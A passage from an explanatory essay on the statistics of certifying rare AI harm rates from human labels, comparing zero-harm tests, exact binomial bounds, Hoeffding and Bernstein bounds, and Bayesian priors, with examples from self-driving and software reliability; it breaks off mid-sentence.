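# How many human labels it takes to certify a rare harm rate

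## What a harm rate is and what certifying it requires

A harm rate is the fraction of an AI system's outputs that would be marked harmful if every output were labeled correctly. Evaluators estimate it by having people label each output in a sample as harmful or harmless. Laboratories cite the results to justify releasing a model, and according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight. When the harm is rare, the sample may contain no harmful outputs, and evaluators then have to work out how much that proves about the harm rate.

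Suppose an evaluator has 3,000 labelled responses from a chatbot, none of them harmful, and wants to tell the operator that fewer than 1 response in 1,000 is harmful. She can say with certainty that she found 0 harms in 3,000. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this a descriptive statement and separates it from an inferential claim, which extends to responses that nobody labelled, and an evaluative claim, such as that the chatbot is safe. Statistics can support the inferential claim but not the evaluative one, which depends on whether she counted the right thing. If a team defined bad behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", the definition would be precise, but the team would learn nothing about safety from counting those responses.

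### Population, unit and labelling rule

Kaur stresses that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how responses are elicited, scored and sampled. A claim about the rate among unlabelled responses therefore has no definite meaning until the evaluator settles the population, the unit and the labelling rule.

The population is the full set of items that the claim is about. "This chatbot's responses" is ambiguous because it could mean every response the chatbot sent last month, only those to adults writing in English, or its responses to prompts written by a red team (testers who try to provoke bad behaviour). The description of the population should also include the system's settings. Chouldechova and colleagues list the system prompt and the sampling temperature among these, since the same model can answer the same prompt differently under different settings.

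A random sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. If all the harm arises in a language that makes up almost none of the test set but almost all of the real traffic, a test of nearly any practical size can show no harm while the deployed chatbot regularly causes harm. Kaur argues more generally that without some assumption linking test inputs to real ones, a clean test puts no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment.

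A test can also overstate the harm rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, where an automated grader found 91% of the new GPT-5 model's responses compliant. The other 9% doesn't show how often such conversations go badly in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the test cases for being likely to produce failures. OpenAI warns that error rates on these cases do not represent average traffic.

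The unit of a harm rate is whatever receives one label: a response, a prompt, a conversation or a user. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, but only 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Under a limit of 0.1%, the same traffic would pass if counted by message and fail if counted by user. These figures measure user behavior rather than harmful responses, but the choice of unit matters for harm rates in the same way.

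Converting a harm rate from one unit to another, such as from responses to conversations, also depends on how the harms are distributed. Suppose 1 response in 2,000 is harmful and every conversation has twenty responses. If harms occur independently, about 1 conversation in 100 contains at least one. If they cluster so that all twenty responses in an affected conversation are harmful, only 1 conversation in 2,000 does.

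Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, left unclear whether its results gave a harm rate per prompt or per response. According to Kaur, the test used 328 prompts with five sampled responses each, or 1,640 responses in all, and the card reported four cases in which the model's response was more harmful than a fixed refusal. Those four cases are prompts, so the rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive responses, but the card doesn't disclose enough to calculate the rate per response. If a prompt was flagged when at least one of its five responses was bad, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 bad responses, which is a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%.

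Red-teaming by hand needs an even larger unit. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the previous answer, has run only one trial.

That leaves the labelling rule, which fixes what counts as harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two models under one type of attack. A model's rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator, while human labels put the two models at 4.2% and 5.0%. One evaluator scored responses from 1 to 5, and raising its cutoff from 3 to 5 lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. Some of the disagreement was clearly error, as when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. But evaluators also disagreed where neither side was plainly wrong. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about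 pirates who demand a victim's underwear, which two evaluators flagged for violence and two others classified as parody.

The eight evaluators disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 responses, almost 11%. Attack prompts probably produce more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does, so that share shouldn't be assumed for a deployed chatbot. Still, a limit of 0.1% leaves very little room for disputed cases. Human labels can be disputed too. Wan and colleagues used a single annotator, whose guideline required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news but not for weapons instructions, and another annotator might have labeled some responses differently. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A label can therefore be "correct" only in the sense that it properly applies a stated rule, and 23 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues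 reviewed gave no definition of harm.

### Three tasks for the same labels

Once those choices are made, the harm rate is a single number, p, the chance that an item picked at random from the population is harmful. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) model human labels as independent yes/no (Bernoulli) draws at rate p. One use they have in mind is letting a provider certify that the rate of policy-violating responses stays below a threshold. The model assumes that labellers make no mistakes and that no item's label depends on another's, and real labelling can break both assumptions.

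An evaluator might use such draws to bound the rate, which means showing that it lies below some ceiling. She might instead use them to decide between two rates, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, with a limited chance of error in each direction, or to estimate the rate to a stated precision, such as within 20% of its true value.

Bounding a rate, estimating it and comparing it with another rate can require vastly different amounts of data, so a sample size means very little unless the task is named. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study of self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock, calculates the mileage for each task using the death rate of American human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion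 miles. If the cars are actually 20% better than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing that they are better takes about 11 billion miles, forty times the first figure. This comparison makes bounding look a little easier than it is, because the 275 million miles assume no deaths during the test, while the 11 billion are needed largely because a 20% improvement is so small.

Comparing two systems is harder than certifying one, because neither rate is known. According to Kaur, certifying one model against a harm rate of 1 in 100 at the 5% level takes 299 prompts without a harm, whereas detecting that a second model has half the first one's rate of 1 in 100 takes about 3,679 prompts per model at 80% power.

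### Tolerance, false certification and power

The evaluator wants to show that the chatbot's harm rate is below a fixed tolerance, q, here 1 in 1,000. Certifying the chatbot means declaring its harm rate below q using a rule whose chance of error she set in advance. If she chooses q after seeing what the labels support, the stated chance of error no longer applies.

The rule can go wrong in two ways. The first is to certify a system that it should have refused. The false-certification probability, alpha, is the largest chance of this error over all systems whose harm rate is at or above the tolerance. A chatbot that does harm in 1 response in 20 would be caught quickly, so for any sensible rule the worst case is a chatbot with a harm rate exactly at the tolerance of 1 in 1,000. The evaluator sets alpha at 5%.

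Alpha is a property of the rule, so that 5% is not the chance that a certified system is bad. That chance also depends on how likely the system was to be bad before testing. Suppose we test 1,000 systems, of which 900 sit at the tolerance and 100 never do harm, and the rule certifies 5% of the bad ones and 95% of the good ones. The rule then certifies 45 bad systems and 95 good ones, so about a third of the certificates are false. Kaur accounts for prior belief explicitly, setting the required strength of evidence from the prior odds that the system is unsafe and from how bad it would be to release an unsafe system relative to a needless delay.

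The opposite mistake is to refuse a system whose true harm rate is below the tolerance. Kalra and Paddock point out that wrongly refusing self-driving cars could delay a technology that saves lives. Power, written 1 − beta, is the chance that the rule certifies a system with a given true harm rate below the tolerance, so the evaluator has to specify that rate. A test that certifies only when every sample is clean will always pass a chatbot that never does harm. But if the chatbot's true rate is 1 in 2,000, which is well within the tolerance, 3,000 of its responses contain 1.5 harms on average, and the same test will often refuse it. With beta also set at 5%, the evaluator needs a rule that certifies such a chatbot at least 95% of the time.

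A chatbot with a harm rate of, say, 0.9 in 1,000 meets the tolerance, but the rule isn't guaranteed to pass it. A refusal therefore doesn't show that the harm rate exceeds the tolerance.

### How much evidence one label gives

Whether 3,000 labels can keep both errors at 5% depends on how strongly a single label favours one rate over the other. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which for yes/no labels is

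kl(p,q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Here p is the true rate of "harmful" labels and q is the rate to rule out. A "harmful" label is p/q times as probable at rate p as at rate q, and the logarithm of that ratio is the evidence the label gives for p over q. For a "harmless" label, the evidence is the logarithm of (1 − p)/(1 − q). The formula weights each logarithm by how often that label occurs, so kl(p,q) is the average evidence per label, in natural-log units. When p = 0, the "harmful" term counts as zero.

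Taking logarithms lets us add the evidence from independent labels. For a chatbot that never does harm, each label contributes kl(0, 0.001), or about 0.0010005, so 3,000 labels contribute about 3.0. Since e to the power 3.0 is about 20, 3,000 labels with no harm are about 20 times as probable from a harmless chatbot as from one with a harm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, the gap to the 1 in 1,000 tolerance is half as large, but the average evidence per label falls by a factor of 6.5, to about 0.000154.

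Ham and colleagues note that the order of the two rates matters. For example, kl(0.001, 0) is infinite because one harmful response rules out a rate of zero, whereas no number of harmless responses can completely rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

The formula shows most clearly that a gap of a given size can be easy or hard to detect, depending on where it lies. The two values in each of the four pairs below differ by 0.001.

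| True rate p | Rate to rule out q | Average evidence per label, kl(p,q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0010005 |
| 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.0000523 |
| 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.0000106 |
| 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.0000020 |

On average, a label from a system with no harms carries about 500 times as much evidence for distinguishing a rate of zero from 0.001 as a label from a system with a rate of 0.5 carries for distinguishing 0.5 from 0.499. Each label near one half has more weight individually, since a harmful label shifts the log-likelihood ratio by about 0.002 against the rate of 0.499 and a harmless one shifts it by about 0.002 in favour. But the two kinds arrive almost equally often, so they nearly cancel, whereas a system with no harms produces only harmless labels, which all count in the same direction. In 1,000 responses, a rate of 0.5 produces about 500 harms, give or take 16 by chance, so the expected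 difference of one harm between 0.5 and 0.499 is much smaller than the chance variation. A rate of 0.001 produces about one harm, give or take one, while a rate of zero never produces any.

A mean-gap method is a sample-size calculation that uses only the absolute difference between the two rates. That difference is 0.001 in every row of the table, so the method gives the same number of labels for distinguishing a harmless chatbot from one that does harm once in 1,000 responses as for distinguishing a harm rate of 49.9% from one of 50%.

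## How many labels a test with zero harms needs

The simplest way to certify a low harm rate is a zero-harm test, which certifies a system only if none of the labelled items is harmful. A chatbot whose harm rate sits exactly at the tolerance q gives a harmless response with probability 1 − q, so it gives n harmless responses in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. That is the test's false-certification probability, so the evaluator needs enough labels that

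(1 − q)^n ≤ alpha, which means n ≥ ln(1/alpha) / −ln(1 − q).

With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and alpha at 5%, the test needs 2.9957 divided by 0.0010005, or 2,994.2 labels, which she rounds up to 2,995. If she planned a zero-harm test on 3,000 responses, five more than the test needs, and found no harm, she can certify the chatbot.

| Tolerance q | Labels needed, alpha = 5% | Labels needed, alpha = 1% |
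|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Making the tolerance ten times stricter requires ten times as many labels, but cutting alpha from 5% to 1% requires only about 54% more. Population size hardly matters. A random sample of 2,995 responses supports the claim about equally well whether the chatbot sends a million responses a month or a billion.

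Kalra and Paddock use the same formula for miles driven without a failure, and they note the car industry sometimes works with 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that standard, 693 clean labels would be enough for a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. But a chatbot with a harm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass half the time, so a clean test means little unless the evaluator states alpha.

### The rule of three and the exact upper bound

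The same calculation, in reverse, gives an upper bound on the harm rate from a clean sample of any size n. The bound is the harm rate at which a sample would have a 5% chance of being clean, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is very close to 3/n, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. At a rate of 3/n, a sample contains three harms on average and has only about a 5% chance of containing none.

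Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In one of their examples, none of 167 patients had a reaction, so the reaction rate could still be as high as 1.8%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) returns to this example. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the rule for surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their series of operations, and recommended it for samples above 30. The rule gives 10% for a sample of 30, where the exact bound is 9.5%, and 0.1% for a sample of 3,000, where the exact bound is 0.0998%.

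The exact bound is a special case of a method that Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, devised for any number of harms. If x of n items are harmful, the upper bound is the rate p_U at which x or fewer harms would have probability alpha:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n,k) · p_U^k · (1 − p_U)^(n−k) = alpha,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. When x is zero, only the first term remains and the equation becomes (1 − p_U)^n = alpha. One harm in 3,000 responses raises the bound from 0.0998% to 0.158%. Certifying whenever the bound falls below the tolerance is the same rule as the test, so the two can't disagree.

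The more familiar interval, the estimated rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is useless when a test finds no harms, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at a harm rate of zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns medical researchers that the common approximate methods do not apply when no adverse events have been observed.

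Software can also give a larger bound than 3/n, because many programs report two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that when no harms are found, the "95%" interval really has 97.5% confidence, because the rate can't fall below the lower limit of zero. For 3,000 clean labels, the interval's upper limit is 0.123%, which is above the tolerance. The evaluator would need 3,688 clean labels to bring it below. Certification should use a one-sided bound, since only a rate that is too high counts against the system. But StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* cautions that users have to choose between one-sided and two-sided intervals beforehand and keep to that choice whatever they observe. Otherwise the interval can cover the true rate less than 95% of the time.

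### How often an acceptable system passes

The test can also fail a system whose true harm rate p is below the tolerance q. Such a system passes with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to alpha^(p/q) when n is the smallest number that satisfies the formula. With alpha at 5%, a chatbot at half the tolerance passes about 22% of the time, and one at a tenth of the tolerance passes about 74% of the time. These percentages are nearly the same for every small tolerance. An evaluator who tests against 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 needs about a hundred times as many labels and still rejects about 78% of the systems at half the tolerance.

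To pass 95% of the time, a chatbot would need a harm rate of about 1 in 58,000, which is 58 times lower than the tolerance of 1 in 1,000. The zero-harm test is therefore a good choice only if the evaluator expects a true rate of zero or close to it. Labelling more responses under the same rule makes any other chatbot less likely to pass, because each extra response is another chance to find a harm.

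The refusals are also odd because, as Kaur points out, a single harm in a large enough sample is evidence for the lower of two harm rates, since the higher rate predicts more harms. Exactly one harm in 2,995 responses is about 2.2 times as probable from a chatbot with a rate of 1 in 2,000 as from one with a rate of 1 in 1,000. The chatbot still fails the zero-harm test, which is defensible because evidence of 2.2 to 1 is far too weak to certify anything.

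### Allowing a few harms

An evaluator who expects a low but non-zero harm rate can label more responses and let the chatbot pass with a few harms. To allow up to c harms, she needs the smallest number of labels, n, at which a chatbot whose harm rate equals the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of producing c harms or fewer. The table gives n for a tolerance of 1 in 1,000.

| Harms allowed | Labels needed | Pass rate if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Pass rate if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
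|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 99% |

If a chatbot's true harm rate is a tenth of the tolerance, allowing one harm in the test is worth the extra labels, because it takes 58% more labels and cuts the chance of wrongly failing the chatbot from 26% to 8%. If the rate is half the tolerance, the chance of passing rises slowly as more harms are allowed. With three allowed, the chatbot still fails more often than it passes, and a 95% pass rate takes about 31,400 labels with up to 22 harms allowed.

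The two chatbots are hard to tell apart because their harm counts overlap. In 7,752 responses, a chatbot at the tolerance produces 7.8 harms on average and one at half the tolerance produces 3.9, but either count can vary by two or three by chance. In 31,400 responses, the averages are 31.4 and 15.7, and the counts vary by only about 4 to 6 harms by chance.

Sample sizes between the table's rows waste labels. With 4,000 labels, the evaluator still can't allow a single harm, because a chatbot at the tolerance would produce one or none about 9% of the time, which is more than alpha. Requiring zero harms lowers that chatbot's chance of passing to 1.8%, but a chatbot with half the tolerated harm rate then passes only 13.5% of the time, less often than with 2,995 labels. Exact methods have this drawback because harms come in whole numbers, so the actual chance of error is usually below alpha and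 the test is stricter than the evaluator intended. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that some regulators require exact intervals because their coverage never falls below the stated level. The evaluator can avoid most of the waste by choosing a sample size from the table.

### Why the allowance comes first

Each row of the table limits the chance of false certification to 5% only if the evaluator chose that row before seeing any labels. Suppose she plans a zero-harm test on 2,995 responses and finds one harm. She then switches to the rule for 4,742 labels, which allows one harm, labels another 1,747 responses, finds no more harms and certifies the chatbot.

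If the chatbot is exactly at the tolerance, it has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first look. It also has a 15.0% chance of showing exactly one harm there, and then a 17.4% chance of showing none in the extra labels, which adds 2.6 percentage points. Her procedure's false-certification probability is therefore 7.6%. The planned test on 4,742 labels doesn't have this problem, because a chatbot that starts with 2,995 clean responses still fails if it then produces two or more harms.

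If the evaluator is willing to extend the sample again after a second harm and after a third, moving down the table each time, a chatbot at the tolerance has about a 10.8% chance of passing. With no limit on the number of labels, an evaluator who rechecked after each label would eventually certify any chatbot at the tolerance, although it might take an enormous number. Throwing the first sample away and drawing a new one is no better, since two attempts at the zero-harm test give a chatbot at the tolerance almost a 10% chance of passing, and ten attempts give it a 40% chance.

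A final count of "1 harm in 4,742" looks the same whether an evaluator planned that sample size or extended the sample to reach it. A dated record of the planned sample size and the number of harms allowed lets a reader tell the difference. Evaluators can add labels in stages without raising alpha, but only if their rules account for the extra looks from the start.

A developer may prefer to fix the chatbot after a harm and then test it again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss this case for safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. They conclude that running the repaired program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix. On that reasoning, the fixed chatbot is a different chatbot,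 so its count of clean labels starts at zero.

### Rates too low to test

Engineers in other fields faced the 1/q growth of the label count long before anyone tested chatbots. Civil aircraft are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

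Littlewood and Strigini then ask how much an observer with no prior opinion can learn from a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. In their model, the probability that it survives a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, the observer should give even odds that the program will last another 1,000. To give even odds that it will last another billion hours, she would have to watch it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They say that better statistics can't solve this problem, because the observations contain too little information.

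Kalra and Paddock similarly conclude that test-driving alone cannot show that self-driving cars are safe as far as deaths are concerned. They calculate that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. For injuries and crashes, which are far more common, a few million miles could be enough. Their objection to relying on failure-free testing therefore applies only to very low rates.

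Responses are much easier to collect than miles of driving, so the practical limit for a chatbot is labelling time. At one minute per label, a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 takes about 50 hours of labelling and a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 takes about 5,000. Kaur calculates that with a ceiling of 100,000 prompts, for any rate p below about 1 in 72,000, even a test with no harms couldn't halve the odds that the harm rate is p rather than half of p.

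Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to their argument after twenty years. They objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit, often 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, and said the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But with more test runs, other doubts become more important, such as whether the "test oracle" is trustworthy. The test oracle is the procedure that decides whether each run was a failure, which in a chatbot test is the job of human labellers.

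### Using evidence from before the test

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, object that the 275 million mile figure leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Their method is Bayesian, so it starts with beliefs about how likely different failure rates are and updates them with the test results. It requires only one judgement, the probability that the car already meets a strict engineering goal. Many sets of beliefs fit that judgement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the car.

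With 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. With only 10% prior confidence, the requirement is 476 million, far more than Kalra and Paddock's figure. Applied to a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 with an engineering goal of 1 in 10,000, the same formula gives these numbers of clean labels:

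| Prior confidence that the harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean labels needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

These numbers aren't directly comparable with 2,995, because "95% confidence" here means a 95% probability that the harm rate is below the tolerance, given the prior belief. An alpha of 5% doesn't provide that probability. In the first row, the evaluator was 90% confident before she labelled anything, and the 830 labels only reduce her doubt from 10% to 5%. Most of the confidence comes from the prior, so the case for certifying depends on how good her reasons were for the initial 90%.

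Engineering can provide good reasons, such as Zhao and colleagues' example of simple safety subsystems that can stop a car and that engineers can verify separately from the machine-learning parts. A record of past success is weaker evidence than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes that is 6/7, or about 86%, and this assumes that the new product is truly similar to the old ones, which they doubt is usually the case.

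*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* observes that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice when the event has never occurred. For a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, a prior that treats all harm rates as equally likely requires 2,994 clean labels, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, requires about 1,920. The paper recommends using all the available information openly, arguing that it is better to be "candid than conservative". That suits a developer making her own decision, but a regulator who doesn't share her prior has less reason to accept the result. The zero-harm test has the advantage that its 5% doesn't depend on anyone's prior.

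Engineers can also design a system so that no single component needs such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also rely on separate, redundant safety mechanisms. Similarly, a chatbot with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a filter that misses 1 in 100 harms would have a combined harm rate of 1 in 100,000, but only if the filter misses 1 in 100 of the harms that this chatbot actually produces. Littlewood and Strigini report that, in experiments, combining programs written by separate teams improved reliability by much less than independent failures would imply, partly because an input that makes one program fail is likely to be hard for the others too.

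## Sample sizes computed from the difference between two rates

For a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the zero-harm test needs 2,995 labels, whereas a standard formula based on the difference between two rates may give about 1.5 million. Either sample is large enough to keep the false-certification probability at 5%. The second is much larger because it must be enough for any two rates that are 0.001 apart. Some researchers also use the difference to argue that no test could work with fewer labels, but that conclusion can be false for rare harms.

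### Hoeffding's inequality

Sample-size calculations usually start from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average falls far from its expected value. If n independent labels have a true harm rate p, the probability that the observed rate is at least t below p is at most exp(−2nt²).

To get a sample size from this, the evaluator first sets that chance equal to alpha and solves for t, which gives √(ln(1/alpha)/(2n)). Adding t to the observed harm rate gives her an upper bound on the true rate. She then requires this bound to be no higher than the tolerance q. If she finds no harms, the observed rate is zero and the requirement becomes

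√(ln(1/alpha)/(2n)) ≤ q, or n ≥ ln(1/alpha)/(2q²).

With q at 1 in 1,000 and alpha at 5%, that is 2.9957 divided by 0.000002, or 1,497,867 labels, 500 times as many as the zero-harm test requires. If all of those responses were harmless, the exact method would put the harm rate below about 1 in 500,000. A chatbot with a harm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have less than 1 chance in 10^650 of producing such a sample, although the evaluator only required that chance to be at most 5%.

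Because the tolerance q is squared, making it ten times stricter takes a hundred times as many labels. The sample size is therefore about 1/(2q) times that of the zero-harm test, which is a modest factor when the tolerance is loose. *CORE-RL* (2026) tests reinforcement-learning policies (programs that learn how to act by trial and error). It uses the exact bound and needs about 45 episodes without a failure to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would require 461.

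At very strict tolerances the formula becomes unusable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certification scheme for AI regulation that borrows aviation's limit of one failure in a billion. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for 99% confidence in advance, so that developers can plan their resources. Even with no failures, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10^18 samples. If each sample either passed or failed, a zero-failure test would need 4.6 billion. At a million samples a second, the zero-failure test would take about 77 minutes, and the sample required by Hoeffding's inequality would take about 73,000 years. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does the zero-failure calculation for the same limit at 95% confidence and gets three billion runs. It proposes to avoid many of these runs by analysing part of the program mathematically.

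Most of the factor of 500 comes from the variance. A yes/no label with rate p has variance p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold at every rate, so its exponent uses this maximum variance for every label. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the true variance is 0.000999, about 250 times smaller. The remaining factor of two comes from the shape of the distribution. Hoeffding's limit falls off like the tail of a bell curve, but a count of rare harms can't go below zero, so very low counts are less likely than a bell curve implies.

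KL divergence gives another way to see the loss. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives Hoeffding's inequality from a stronger one, in which the KL divergence between the observed and true rates takes the place of 2t² in the exponent. With no harms, the stronger limit is exp(−n · kl(0,q)), which equals (1 − q)^n, so it gives the zero-harm test exactly. The step down to Hoeffding uses Pinsker's inequality, which for yes/no labels is

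kl(p,q) ≥ 2(p − q)².

For rates of 0 and 0.001, this replaces 0.0010005 with 0.000002, which is about 500 times smaller, while for rates of 0.499 and 0.5 both values are about 0.000002.

### A worst-case bound applied to hallucinations

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses a bound of this kind in a working system. The system puts one question to Llama 3.3 70B repeatedly, and an automatic verifier marks each answer as valid or hallucinated. After each answer, the system adds a margin to the observed hallucination rate. If the total is no higher than a chosen limit, the system returns the next answer to the user. It abstains if the observed rate minus the margin is above the limit, or if neither condition has been met after 40 answers.

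The margin after n answers is √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/delta)/(2n)), where delta is the allowed chance of error, again 5%. This is Hoeffding's margin plus a slowly growing term meant to allow for checking after every answer. Mohandas concludes that the number of answers needed grows roughly as ln(1/delta)/gap², where gap is the distance between the question's hallucination rate and the limit.

The experiments used a limit of 40%, where this adds few labels. The formula can certify a question after 17 clean answers, compared with 6 for a fixed-size zero-harm test. But with a cap of 40 answers, the lowest limit it could certify is about 26%, while 40 clean answers in a fixed-size test support a limit of 7.2%. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the formula would need about 3.4 million clean answers to a single question, over 1,100 times as many as the zero-harm test. The freedom to stop at any point accounts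 for a factor of only about 2.3 in that difference.

Mohandas chose Hoeffding's bound because it makes few assumptions and adapts to early stopping. Mohandas also argues that bounds based on the variance become unreliable when the verifier is noisy or when hallucination rates differ between inputs. I expect these last two reasons to matter little for yes/no labels, because the rate determines the variance and the exact binomial bound assumes only independence, as Hoeffding's does.

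The zero-harm test also remains valid when harm rates differ between items. If the items are independent and their harm rates average q, the chance that all n are clean is at most (1 − q)^n. Verifier errors distort every bound equally, because each bound limits the rate at which the verifier flags answers. A verifier that misses half the hallucinations halves that rate.

The better reasons for using a worst-case bound are practical ones. Its formula is simple and needs no guess about the true rate, and its mistakes are mostly failures to certify. For rates near one half, it needs only about 2.2 times as many labels as an ordinary normal calculation. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) used Hoeffding's inequality to certify which action an AI agent should take after a failure. With a margin of 40 percentage points between success rates, the share of valid certificates rose from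 40.5% at 64 runs per action to 97.9% at 128. With a margin of 6 points, it stayed below 0.1% even at 512 runs. The tests produced no false certificates. Much of the difficulty with small margins would remain without the worst-case bound, because if both success rates are near one half, the normal calculation also needs about 1,500 runs per action to detect a 6-point difference with a 5% chance of each type of error.

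### Putting the variance back

The normal approximation avoids the worst-case variance by estimating the variance from the sample. Its upper bound is p̂ + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence. When no harms are found, this bound is zero whatever the sample size, so an evaluator who relied on it could certify a chatbot after one harmless response.

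It also does badly when the sample contains a few harms. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2024) simulated an event with a rate of 1 in a million, drawing 100,000 samples at each of several sizes. The table shows how often four kinds of two-sided 95% interval contained the true rate.

| Events expected in the sample | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Chernoff |
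|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

With five expected events, almost all the normal interval's misses understate the harm rate, which is the more dangerous error. About 12.5% of samples contain two or fewer events, and in those samples the estimated rate and estimated variance are both too low, so the upper limit falls below the true rate.

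The normal approximation can be inaccurate even with many labels if the sample contains few harms. Bai and Lam use the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds the approximation's error, to show that the guarantee depends on the expected number of harms, np. Even if the evaluator knew the variance, the bound for a rare harm would be about 0.47/√(np). At the tolerance of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 contains three harms on average, so the bound is about 27 percentage points. The evaluator can't safely judge from the observed count whether np is large enough, because that inference relies on a similar approximation.

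The approximation is more useful for planning a large test. With variances calculated at rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the formula gives about 31,500 labels, close to the 31,400 from the exact calculation.

Wilson's interval uses the variance at each candidate rate instead of at the observed rate, so it keeps a positive width when there are no harms. Its one-sided upper limit is then z²/(n + z²), or about 2.7/n. With this limit, the evaluator could certify her chatbot after 2,703 clean labels, but a chatbot whose harm rate equals the tolerance would pass 6.7% of the time instead of 5%. Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval for anyone who needs a guarantee and Wilson's for everyone else.

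Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account and still gives a guarantee. It limits the chance of an observed rate at least t below the true one to

exp(−nt² / (2(σ² + t/3))),

where σ² is the variance of one label. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate σ², because she is testing the rate q, which makes the variance q(1 − q). With no harms, t equals q, and the required number of labels is close to (8/3) · ln(1/alpha)/q. The requirement again grows as 1/q, with a constant 2.7 times that of the zero-harm test. The Chernoff bound that Bai and Lam use does slightly better, at 2 ln(1/alpha)/q in its one-sided form.

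If the labels are severity scores between 0 and 1, the average no longer determines the variance. Empirical-Bernstein bounds estimate it from the sample and add a term to cover the error in that estimate. A common form of the upper bound is

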